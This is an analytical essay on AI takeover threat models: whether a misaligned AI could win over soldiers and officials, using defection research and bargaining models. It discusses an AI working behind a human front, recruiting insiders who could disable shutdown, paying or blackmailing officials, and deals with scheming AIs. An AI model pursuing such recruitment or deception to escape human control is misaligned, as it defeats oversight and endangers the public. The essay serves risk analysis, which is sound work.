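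Danger can also lead people to defect to a challenger, or to any outsider, without a shared identity. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) studies ethnic insurgents who joined forces with the state they had been fighting. He develops his theory using Sunni insurgents in Iraq and tests it on Kashmir and Sri Lanka. He identifies lethal competition between insurgent factions as an important cause, with insurgents going over to the state when their own side was trying to kill them.

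Premise 4 is therefore false as stated. An AI might recruit people who have no better protector, such as an officer facing prison, a faction about to lose a civil war, or an official whose secrets it had obtained. But dependence ties people less strongly to a challenger than to a ruler. The residents of Dahiet al-Assad already had their apartments, while an AI that has not yet won can mostly just promise future protection, unless it already controls money or systems that people rely on. Most soldiers are also not desperate. The argument from missing ties still suggests that an AI would find it hard to win over an ordinary army, but it gives much less assurance that an AI could not recruit particular people.

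### People who care about AI

Some people already feel attached to AI systems. According to international survey results in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month and 15% do so daily. One in five would rely on such support even knowing that it isn't "genuine".

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet interact socially with AI. It then surveyed 1,000 such users in May. If these personal conversations ended, 24% would miss them a lot and 36% would not miss them at all (Elon University, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*). Only 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family, or about 3% of US adults who use the internet.

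People who use AI do not necessarily trust it. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four said they trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". Political trust may be more relevant to defection. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed around 1,058 people across 70 countries and found that 38% trust AI more than government representatives to make decisions on their behalf. This may reflect distrust of the representatives as much as trust in AI.

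None of these figures measures willingness to help an AI take power. Someone can love a chatbot and still be horrified by a coup and refuse to help with it. People are also attached to a particular companion, while the system seeking power might be a different one, and might threaten the companion too.

A few people go further and approve of AI succeeding humanity. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, discusses an October post in which Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. Torres, a fierce critic of such ideas, asserts that practically nobody outside a tiny community wants AI to take over, but offers no survey evidence. Approval can also depend on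 which AI takes over. Torres describes a scenario called "AI 2040" in which people willingly hand power to AIs they consider virtuous. Someone who wanted that outcome would have a strong reason to oppose a misaligned AI, as long as they could tell it from a virtuous one.

Real supporters might matter even if they are rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 (an invented figure) would help a misaligned AI out of conviction, and a single insider could disable the means of shutting it down. If 100 people have the necessary access and they resemble the general population, the chance that at least one is a supporter is about 10%. With 1,000 people, it is 63%. A small percentage of supporters in a survey is therefore not reassuring when one person is enough, though it would be much more reassuring if the AI needed most of an army.

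Such people would be believers, and models of bandwagoning do not describe them. A believer may help the AI when its chances are poor, expecting no reward and perhaps expecting to die. Paine's model could represent a believer with a very high π_trans, but the number would then stand for his convictions rather than his prospects, and the model does not explain where convictions come from. Governments would also need to look for believers earlier than for bandwagoners, since a believer could act long before the AI seemed likely to win.

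### An AI behind a human front

All of this assumes that soldiers know they are dealing with an AI. The AI could instead work through a human leader or movement, supplying money, plans and propaganda while staying hidden. Soldiers would then respond to the human they saw. If the leader shared their religion and grievances, they might refuse to fire on his followers, trust his word and expect him to treat them well. The standard explanations would predict the soldiers' behavior as well as they do in other cases. They would be wrong only about what would actually happen to the soldiers, which would depend on an AI the soldiers didn't know was involved.

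The front's own identity would limit whom it could win over. A Sunni militia leader would frighten Alawite officers just as much if an AI were advising him. But an AI with no identity of its own could support different leaders for different audiences, if it could keep them from sharing information.

Soldiers who learned halfway through a revolt that an AI was behind it might still not abandon it. Gallopin describes how the head of the 2011 Tunisian mutiny won over two more units by pretending to act on orders. When his colleagues discovered the lie, they stayed with him because the alternative was to fight him. Soldiers in a revolt led by an AI might feel equally stuck, though an AI's involvement is a far more alarming discovery than a colleague's bluff.

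The government would also have to persuade soldiers that its warning about a hidden AI was true. During the first protests in Syria, a newspaper suggested that Israel's defense ministry had stirred them up with text messages, and other articles blamed the United States. Soldiers who had heard such stories about every previous opponent would have good reason to dismiss the warning, even if it were correct.

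## Whether an AI's promises of reward could be believed

An AI that shares no faith or home town with an officer can still offer him private rewards for his support. Human challengers rely heavily on this kind of patronage, which includes jobs, money and protection. But a challenger hands out most of these rewards after it wins, when it has already received the help. This creates a commitment problem, because an officer won't believe a promise if the challenger will later gain by breaking it and nobody will be able to punish the challenger.

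### Why a ruler needs supporters who can remove him

The economist Roger Myerson (2008) modeled this problem for human rulers in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader who wins power on an island collects its income every year. Challengers arrive at random, and he has to defeat each in battle to stay in power. For that he needs captains, who bear a cost in every battle and fight only if they expect him to pay them for as long as he rules. Between battles he can govern without them, so he is then tempted to keep their pay.

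A captain is willing to fight if his yearly pay is at least

c × (δ + λ) / p

- c is what one battle costs him.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which he discounts future pay.
- λ (lambda) is the average number of challengers per year.
- p is the chance that his leader wins.

In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year, a battle costs each captain 5, the discount rate is 5%, and a challenger appears every five years on average. Suppose the leader and his rivals have 30 captains each, so he wins half his battles. Each captain then needs 2.5 a year, or 75 in total, which leaves the leader 15 a year. Continuing this arrangement is worth 100 to him. If he pays nobody, he keeps 90 a year until the next challenger beats him, which is worth 360, so he cheats. The captains foresee this, so none of them fights for him and he never takes power.

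A leader can make his promises believable by having a court, Myerson's term for a regular gathering where supporters learn how the leader treats the others. An absolute leader has no court and deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain leaves but the rest don't find out. With a weak court the captains talk to each other, so if he cheats one, he loses them all when the next challenger arrives. With a strong court they can also depose him at once. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he prefers the 100 and the captains can believe his promise.

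In this example, an absolute leader cannot recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 for a leader with a weak court and 38 for one with a strong court. Leaders who can choose the size of their following just before battle end up with 30 captains each, so a leader without a strong court gets no support. Myerson proves that this holds quite generally, as long as a bigger force has a reasonable advantage in battle. A leader therefore becomes stronger by giving his supporters the power to remove him.

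Each captain also needs to believe that enough others will fight. If a leader has six captains and a rival has 30, fighting wouldn't be worthwhile for the six even if their leader promised them the island's entire income.

Against weaker rivals, a leader without a strong court can credibly promise his captains some of his income, because he will need captains again. But the share he can credibly promise is at most p × λ / (δ + λ). The table shows this limit for a leader who wins half his battles.

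| How often a challenger appears | Ceiling if he discounts the future at 5% a year | Ceiling at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 40% | 50% |
| Every 100 years | 8.3% | 45% |
| Every 10,000 years | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

A secure ruler is unlikely to keep his promises of reward unless he is very patient. An AI might be more credible than a human in this respect if it expected to exist for thousands of years and cared about later centuries almost as much as this one.

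Myerson also mentions the case of a leader who could cheat his supporters without weakening his position, but sets it aside as trivial. Nobody would help such a leader. A victorious AI might fit this description better than any king has.

### How victorious rulers treat their allies

In 1968 General Hardan al-Tikriti led the army's part in the coup that made Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr president of Iraq. The general became defense minister, but two years later Saddam Hussein persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting against him. Al-Bakr dismissed and later exiled the general, and assassins killed him in Kuwait.

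Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, looked for this pattern among 289 members of ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. The new rulers purged 10.7% of them, meaning that they removed them from the ruling body and from every other post. Among members from the army and security services, they purged 17.1% of key coup plotters but only 3.5% of the rest. Helping the ruler take power apparently put members at risk because it showed that they were willing to overthrow a government. Goldring and Matthews expected civilian plotters to be at the greatest risk, but rulers purged only one out of nine.

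More than four-fifths of the key military plotters escaped a purge, so helping a human challenger was not an absurd gamble. The figures probably make it look a little safer than it was, because some of these regimes fell before the ruler had time to turn on anyone. (The Guatemalan junta in the sample lasted two days.)

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) examines when rulers purge, using data on 438 authoritarian leaders from 1969 to 2003. Rulers who took power by coup were most likely to purge officers in their first few years, when their risk of losing power to another coup was lowest. Sudduth's explanation is that rulers purge when officers are least able to retaliate, rather than when the threat from them is greatest. Suppose that a coup against the ruler would succeed with probability 0.1 now but 0.4 later, once the officers have had time to organize, and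 that success would be worth 0.8 to them. If he leaves them alone, he will later have to give them 0.32 to keep them content. If he weakens them now as far as they will tolerate, he has to leave them only 0.08. He does so if he would lose less from the purge itself than the difference of 0.24.

We can apply the same model to an AI by setting both probabilities to zero, because its human helpers could never overthrow it. The AI then has no reason to purge them or to give them anything.

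Human rulers usually have some reason to keep paying the people around them, because those people could remove them in a coup. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, reproduces a count in which coups account for 205 of the 303 unconstitutional exits of dictators.

### An AI that has already won

The case against believing an AI can be put as follows.

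1. An official who helps an AI take power must wait until it has won for most of his reward. (Uncertain, since it might pay in advance.)
2. A ruler pays an old debt only if it needs the creditor's future support, fears what he or others might do, or wants to pay for reasons of its own. (Close to true by definition.)
3. Once it had won, the AI would not need human supporters. (Uncertain.)
4. Humans could not remove it or do it serious harm. (Likely if its victory is complete, uncertain otherwise.)
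5. No other AI would punish it for cheating humans. (Uncertain.)
6. It would have no wish to keep its word. (Uncertain.)
7. So it would not pay.
8. Officials would realize this in time. (Uncertain.)
9. So promises of reward would not lead them to defect.

Premise 3 matters more than Myerson's formula suggests. His ceiling assumes that a leader without captains is certain to lose the next battle. If an AI would win with probability q even without human help, the ceiling becomes

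λ × (p − q) / (δ + λ − λ × q)

When human help makes no difference, p equals q and the ceiling is zero, however patient the AI is and however many challengers it expects. The captains on the island had leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a consequence it wants to avoid. An AI's human helpers would have leverage early on but might lose it later. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a party whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

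Premise 8 is doubtful because people can misjudge the leaders they support. Myerson's model implies that a ruler like Stalin, who terrorized his own supporters, should never have attracted any. Myerson's explanation is that the early supporters misjudged him. People could misjudge an AI at least as easily, and those who dealt with it only through a human front would be judging the human's promises instead of the AI's.

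### What could make the promise credible

The simplest way for an AI to make its reward believable is to pay in advance. This works for a single quick act, like copying a file, and for a reward the official can enjoy before the AI wins, such as money to clear a debt. It is expensive for a long campaign. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader who replaces his captains has to give each new one an advance of y / λ, where y is a year's pay and λ is the yearly rate at which challengers appear. The advance is five years' pay if challengers come every five years, and a hundred years' pay if they come once a century. The official could also take the money and report the AI. The AI might use blackmail to hold him to the bargain, but that is a threat rather than a promise. Advance payment also secures the reward only until the AI wins, because the new ruler can then decide what the official's savings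 will buy.

A third party, such as a bank, a foreign government or a piece of software, could hold the reward until it was due. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes commitments that AI agents cannot break, but even these rest on assumptions, for example that a payment service enforces its own limits. The paper also cites a warning that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination, which would surely include paying officials to betray a government. Holding rewards this way could be quite reliable while banks and courts work as they do now, but a complete takeover would give the AI control of both. A third party could therefore secure rewards until the AI won, but afterwards only if it remained out of the AI's reach, as it might if the AI had taken over one country and the money was in another.

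Officials might also try to inspect the AI. Experts could in principle study its code, whereas they can't read a general's mind. If they found that the AI was bound to keep its promises and could never change this, rewards would be secure both before and after victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem for the United States, which might want to assure its rivals that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes costly signals, which convey a state's intentions or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. An official would need a foreclosure guarantee that still worked when the AI had become far more capable than the people who checked it, and nobody knows how to build such a guarantee.

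Watching how the AI behaves is easier but proves much less, since even an AI that meant to cheat would behave well until it won. In the model in *Friend or Foe* (2025), a misaligned AI sends the same mix of messages as an aligned one, so observers can't tell them apart by their messages. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises of money or goods that AI agents made in simulated business competitions. The agents kept 31.5% of the promises in neutral emails and 56.9% of those in emails classed as misaligned. The higher figure rests on only 58 promises, the agents may have forgotten the promises they broke rather than meant to deceive, and the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini among them) are well behind today's. Still, ill intent did not make these agents less likely to keep small promises, so a record of keeping them is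 poor evidence that an AI means well.

An AI could also have learned to be honest, even if training failed to give it the goals its developers wanted. It would then keep its promises of reward both before and after victory. The official would have reason to doubt its honesty, though, because an AI secretly seeking power is presumably deceiving its developers and the government. He would have to believe that it lies to them but not to him. Members of criminal gangs do believe this about each other, sometimes correctly. He would also need to know which AIs the promise bound. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the possibility that a deal with one chat instance might not bind the others, and a later model with different goals might ignore it.

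Even an AI that isn't honest might keep its promises to protect its reputation among other AIs. If several AIs shared power after a takeover and had to rely on each other's promises, the others might be less willing to deal with one that cheated its human helpers. The AIs would then be acting as a strong court, and the helpers' rewards would be secure after victory. But Myerson notes that courtiers may not mind if their leader cheats people they regard as alien, and a court of AIs could well regard humans that way.

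Reputation among humans would probably work better if the takeover went country by country. An AI that had won in one country and wanted officials to defect in the next would have good reason to reward the first defectors generously and in public. Myerson recalls Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, who became a great leader partly because he was known for rewarding his captains after victory. This incentive to maintain a reputation would secure rewards after every victory except the last.

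An AI's promise could be credible because it would cost so little to keep. If an AI promised $10 million a year to each of 1,000 officials and then won control of an economy that produced $100 trillion a year, the bill would be 0.01% of output. An AI that cared only about its own goal and felt entirely safe would still keep the money, but a very weak reason to pay would be enough to change that. If the AI saw a 1% chance that cheating would one day cost it 5% of output, perhaps because a stronger AI elsewhere might hold it to account, the expected loss would be 0.05% of output, five times the bill. The promise could also be credible under Myerson's ceiling. With a 5% discount rate and one challenger every 10,000 years, human help would need to raise the AI's chance of winning by only about five percentage points.

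Low cost doesn't make rewards before victory any more certain. After victory, it might be enough to secure them if the AI is even slightly honest or fearful. This is the most serious problem for the case against believing an AI, because that case now needs premises 3 to 6 to be almost exactly true. But the problem applies only to small numbers of people, since rewarding a million soldiers on the same terms would cost the AI 10% of output.

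### When humans make the promises

Some AI safety researchers want humans to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate, and they have run into the same problem in reverse, since the AI would have to trust the humans' promises. The main proposal, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, concerns an AI that secretly works against the company that developed it but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would offer to pay the AI for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or no longer sabotaging safety research. It would hold back most of the payment until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. By then the company would already have had the AI's help, and the AI would have no way to make it pay.

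The AI is now in the position of Myerson's captains, and the remedies are familiar. Redwood Research suggests giving the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so that the AI has to trust the foundation rather than the company. It also wants companies to build a record of small deals with immediate payouts. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* goes further, favoring deals that both sides can see completed in the near term over better long-term promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) aims to let models trust a company when it makes an honest offer. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* calls it "super cheap", as a fraction of all future resources, to buy off AIs that would be satisfied with a modest share.

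An AI has more trouble judging such an offer from a company than an official would have judging an AI's offer. An official can take time to think and ask someone he trusts. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have a great deal of control over what an AI sees. The company can also erase the AI's memory of the negotiation and start again. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment, so AIs will be wary.

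In one experiment with real money, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it objected openly. The model accepted these offers more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money had no more effect than offering to pass its objection on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is a useful start to a track record, but it doesn't show that payment would change the behavior of an AI that was seriously trying to gain power.

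Human promises to AIs have an advantage that an AI's promises to humans would probably lack, because humanity is not a single agent. If a company cheated an AI, trustees, courts, journalists or rival companies might object, and some of them could make the company pay, which is roughly what a strong court does. A victorious AI might control all the institutions that could object. Deals with AIs also depend on timing. *Dealmaking (AI)* lists among the usual assumptions of such deals that the AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage, since an AI that could simply win would have little reason to bargain. An official who wants something from an AI should likewise settle the terms, and preferably collect the reward, before the AI wins.

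### Siding with the aliens' AI

A weak AI could also help a stronger AI take power and hope to be rewarded. Redwood Research guesses that this is less promising than a deal with humans, because humans already exist and can agree on terms in advance. A participant in an online discussion argued instead that humanity is so bad at coordinating and keeping promises that future AIs would very likely reward their helpers better.

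In a thought experiment, the same participant imagined living under the oppression of aliens with foreign values. The aliens are building AI, and they are about as good as present-day humans at coordinating and at deciding where their future is heading. The participant would probably side with the AI, expecting a decent chance of getting something in return. The aliens would probably fail to reward any help, even if the individuals who had promised the reward badly wanted to.

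Matthew Barnett, who has written about trade between humans and AIs, asked why this should hold only for people ruled by aliens. If an AI can credibly promise to reward its helpers there, it should be able to make the same promise on Earth under ordinary laws. AIs could sell their labor, own property and gradually gain influence, while humans retired in great wealth. Anyone who thinks that siding with the aliens' AI is sensible but that peaceful trade with AIs is hopeless would need to explain why the two cases differ.

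Another participant replied that an AI bent on takeover and one content to live alongside humans are hard to tell apart early on, when the difference matters most. A sociopathic AI that did not age and could copy itself would be trustworthy only while human institutions could still punish it.

The sociopath example is a good answer to Barnett, but it wouldn't deter the aliens' victim, because people with little to lose don't need much trust to accept an offer. Suppose life under the aliens is worth 0.05, the AI promises 0.8, and the victim sees a 10% chance that it will pay. The gamble is worth 0.08, so the victim takes it. Someone whose present life is worth 1 would be foolish to accept the same offer.

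Comfortable people can end up in the victim's position if their government is about to fall. Suppose the AI promises Paine's army its present position if it defects, and will leave it with nothing if it fights and loses. Loyalty is then worth the army's present position times p, the government's chance of survival, and defection is worth the same position times the chance that the AI keeps its word. The army defects as soon as it thinks the AI is more likely to keep its word than the government is to survive. While the government has an 80% chance of surviving, hardly any AI could be trusted enough. When that chance falls to 5%, the army does better to defect even if its officers think the AI has only a 6% chance of keeping its word.

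## Whether an AI would need human soldiers and officials to win

An AI would make an army an offer only if it had some use for the army. Human challengers nearly always have one. When a brigade defects, the government loses force it could have used against the challenger, who gains that force if the brigade changes sides. Defecting officials also know how to run the country, though this helps mostly after victory. An AI might need this help as much as any rebel leader, or it might be able to win without it.

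### How much defections help a human challenger

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections by the security forces only when obedience broke down on a large scale. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. When they analyzed the two kinds of campaign separately, defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed but had no statistically significant effect on violent ones.

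The 46 is a ratio of odds. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large-scale defection. If a campaign without defections were as likely to succeed as to fail, defections would raise its odds of success from 1:1 to about 46:1, or its probability of success from 50% to 98% (leaving aside partial successes). With the fourfold figure, the probability would rise from 50% to 82%. These are still large effects, but Stephan and Chenoweth say that their data can't establish causation, because the data don't record the order of events. Bandwagoners defect when a challenger already looks likely to win, so part of the correlation presumably exists because expected success causes defection.

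*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers a narrower set of 40 crises between 1946 and 2014. In each, a dictator faced mostly peaceful mass protests that his police could not contain, so he needed the army.

| Army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed the protests | 19 | 12 | 5 |
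| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the table, most rulers fell even when the army fired on the crowds. This understates the importance of defection, because the table records only the army's first response. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the army cracked down, but mutinies and defections followed and the dictator fled. The table lists Tunisia as a loyalty shift. Wolf's evidence contradicts this, but moving Tunisia to the first row would change little.

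The last column is a better guide to what the protesters gained, since a general who removes the ruler may keep power for himself. They got a transition to democracy in four-fifths of the cases where the army shifted its loyalty and about a quarter of those where it repressed them. (This measure misses challengers who won but did not set up a democracy, as in Iran.)

The type of defection also matters. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) find that soldiers are more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support during nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or switch sides during violent ones. Protesters therefore mostly reduce the number of soldiers opposing them, while a rebel army sometimes gains recruits. This may help explain why Stephan and Chenoweth found no clear effect of defection for violent campaigns. Rebels bring their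 own force, but unarmed protesters can't win a fight against soldiers willing to shoot. An AI that could field its own force would be more like the rebels.

### The claim that an AI could win without people

Even dictators need people to fight for them, administer the country and keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this constraint. The paper is mainly about human plotters, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. They would then need few or no human supporters to seize power, and could later replace even their closest allies. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail, because machines could do the strikers' work.

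If AI systems can do all this for a human plotter, they could presumably do it for themselves. Forethought mentions that a plotter might unknowingly rely on misaligned systems that would help him take power and then seize it for themselves.

Forethought's argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields like strategy and weapons development, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In 2025, Forethought described these abilities as far beyond those of existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. It also points out that a plotter might need only a fraction of a country's forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But those battalions won by keeping the other forces from intervening, so an AI with a small force of its own would also depend on what the rest of the army did.

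In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that governments will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. She expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against the others. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even with different goals.

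Cotra also considers a company whose AI has begun to speed up its own research. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous lead in capability, and the company might develop weapons that threatened the US military. Neither this scenario nor her first, in which governments hand over their forces because they feel they have to, depends on winning over an army.

### A military that people still operate

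Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who studies AI policy, thinks AI takeover scenarios greatly underestimate how hard it would be to overpower a military. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he points out that the United States has over 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases in about 80 foreign countries and territories, thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically guarded, needs people to operate it, and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of it. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of the equipment in his charge, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

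An AI could take over the military's equipment only if the military first replaced much of it with machines that don't need crews. Steckler doubts this will happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them. An AI could instead build its own arsenal, but Steckler expects that would also take a long time, and people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

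He accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to overcome many of them, which makes the worst outcomes improbable. This argument works well if the obstacles are independent. If there are five independent obstacles, each with a 30% chance of disappearing, the chance that all five disappear is about 0.2%. But suppose there is a 25% chance of a major war, and each obstacle has a 90% chance of disappearing if war occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each obstacle still has a 30% chance of disappearing overall, but the chance that all five disappear is now about 15%.

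One reason to worry is Steckler's own finding, in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), that a total war with a country like China would reduce most of the barriers to military AI, because political will would speed up research, reviews and adoption. But mass-producing autonomous drones would still require non-Chinese components that don't yet exist, and the war might be over before the military could adapt. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that competition in war could push militaries to replace people with AI even if they would rather not.

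Forethought and Steckler could both be right, because Forethought describes what very advanced AI could do once institutions had deployed it, while Steckler doubts that the US military will deploy it in that way soon. Steckler's figures cover only the US military, which may change, and an AI might find other countries' forces easier to replace or defeat.

If Steckler is right about the equipment, soldiers' loyalty matters more. An AI that can't operate a tank or launch a drone needs people who can, or at least needs them not to use these weapons against it. The obstacles he lists would protect a government only while the people who operate its weapons stayed loyal. Explanations of defection would then apply to an AI much as they do to a human rebel.

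### What an AI would pay for people it needed

How much an AI would give people for their help depends on how much it needs them. Mohseni models this as humans and an AI bargaining over one unit of resources. The model describes a lasting division of resources rather than a fight for power, so it applies to defectors only by analogy. Three quantities matter most.

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 people add nothing.
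- x_h is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- x̄ ("x-bar") is the share that humans need to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure that the AI depends on.

Suppose that the AI doesn't care about humans at all. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x. It therefore prefers a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if

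θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where "max" means whichever of the two shares is larger. If humans need 30% of resources to match their earlier position and 20% to keep working, θ has to be below 0.7. The table shows what happens on either side of that limit.

| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Any share between 30% and 50% benefits both sides |
| 0.75 | 25% | The AI will pay enough to keep people working, but they are worse off than before AI |
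| 0.85 | 15% | The AI does better without people |

The condition does not depend on the AI's overall capability. A tenfold increase in capability raises what the AI produces alone and what it produces with human help by the same proportion, so the relative value of that help stays the same. An AI that could not run a power station without people might therefore still offer them a good deal even if it were brilliant, while a much weaker AI that could do everything it wanted by itself would offer them nothing.

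The limit also depends on how much humans need. If AI made resources so productive that 5% of them could support people's old standard of living, and people needed no more than that to keep working, a good deal would remain possible until θ reached 0.95. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far.

Mohseni also answers the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. In Mohseni's terms, Smith's argument shows that people would still add something, so θ would be below 1, but not that they would add more than the share they need.

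Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. In the example, by Mohseni's formula, 20% of the resources would leave them with about 77% of their earlier welfare. On the path he simulates, the AI's bargaining power grows with its capability, so humans become worse off than before when θ reaches about 0.34, even though good deals remain possible until it reaches about 0.67.

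Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction, γ, of what the AI could produce at full output (this γ is unrelated to the one in Paine's model). The most the AI would give up to keep people working then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. In the example, an AI with θ at 0.85 would give up at most 15%, which is too little for humans to match their earlier position. If humans could destroy 20% of its full output, it would give up as much as 35%, and they could match that position again.

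An army can give humans both kinds of leverage, since an AI might need its soldiers and they might also be able to harm it. When an army defects to the AI, everyone loses much of the second kind, including people whose work the AI never needed. The officers' reward for defecting does not reflect that loss. But if the damage an army could do stayed the same while the AI's output grew tenfold, γ would fall to a tenth of its former value, so the army's loyalty would protect people less as output grew.

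### Many sellers and few

The discussion so far has treated humans as a single bargaining party, but an official who wants to sell his help may find other officials offering the same thing. Mohseni considers two or more identical groups, each able to supply all the AI needs of some input. Each group names a price, and the AI buys from the cheapest. If a group asks for more than it would have without a deal, a rival can always undercut it. The price therefore falls until the winning group is no better off than it would have been without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

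Suppose that ten colonels each control a brigade, and any one brigade would let the AI win. Victory is worth 1,000 to the AI, and a reward of 1 would leave each colonel as well off as refusing would. If only one colonel had a brigade, he might hold out for several hundred. With ten, the AI can turn to another colonel if one asks for more, so the reward falls to 1. It would be much the same if the AI needed eight brigades, since two colonels would still be left out. If it needed all ten, any colonel could block the victory by holding out, and the rewards could rise a great deal.

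An army that negotiated as a single player, as in Paine's model, could set the terms of its support, because the AI couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Most bandwagoners are more like one officer among thousands who negotiate separately. Such an officer is typically not pivotal, meaning that his choice can't change who wins, so he has little bargaining power.

The same logic can favor people if several AIs compete for human help. Mohseni finds that this competition could raise the human share as high as 1 − θ, the whole value of what people add. But that value falls to zero as AIs stop needing people. Copies of one model, or AIs owned by one developer, might also bargain together instead of competing.

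Mohseni computes a case in which 5% of the population control an input that the AI can't get elsewhere, such as computing and its supply chain. He asks how much the AI would have to care about human welfare for that 5%, and for everyone else, to be at least as well off as they were before AI. The scale runs from 0, where the AI cares only about its own goal, to 1, where it cares only about people.

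| AI's independence (θ) | Care the controlling 5% need | Care everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

Until θ reaches 0.92, the small group can rely on an AI that cares nothing for people. Everyone else starts to depend on the AI's goodwill at a much lower θ. The exact numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two sides' interests, so they matter less than the gap between the groups.

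The gap arises because he assumes that the larger group has less bargaining power and would lose much more if talks failed (80% of its earlier welfare, against 20% for the small group). If the larger group had the small group's bargaining power and losses, it would also need no care from the AI when θ is 0.5. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people whom the AI can easily replace with one another. But because the gap depends on them, the case illustrates how control of a scarce input could protect a few people without establishing how large the effect would be.

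The small group in this example might not include any senior officials. Studies of defection concentrate on generals and ministers because human rulers depend on them, but an AI might depend instead on people such as the operators of a chip factory. Generals would still matter if they could do the AI serious damage.

### Help that comes too late

An AI has the most reason to reward people for helping it while it might still lose, but bandwagoners prefer to join a challenger who is about to win. Suppose a government has ten brigades, each with a strength of 1, and the AI's chance of winning is its share of the total strength on both sides. If a brigade commander changes sides, he gains 2 if the AI wins and rewards him, and loses 1 if the government wins and imprisons him. If he stays loyal, he neither gains nor loses, whoever wins.

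| AI's strength | Chance of winning without the brigade | Chance with it | Trust the commander needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% | 5% |
| 990 | 99% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

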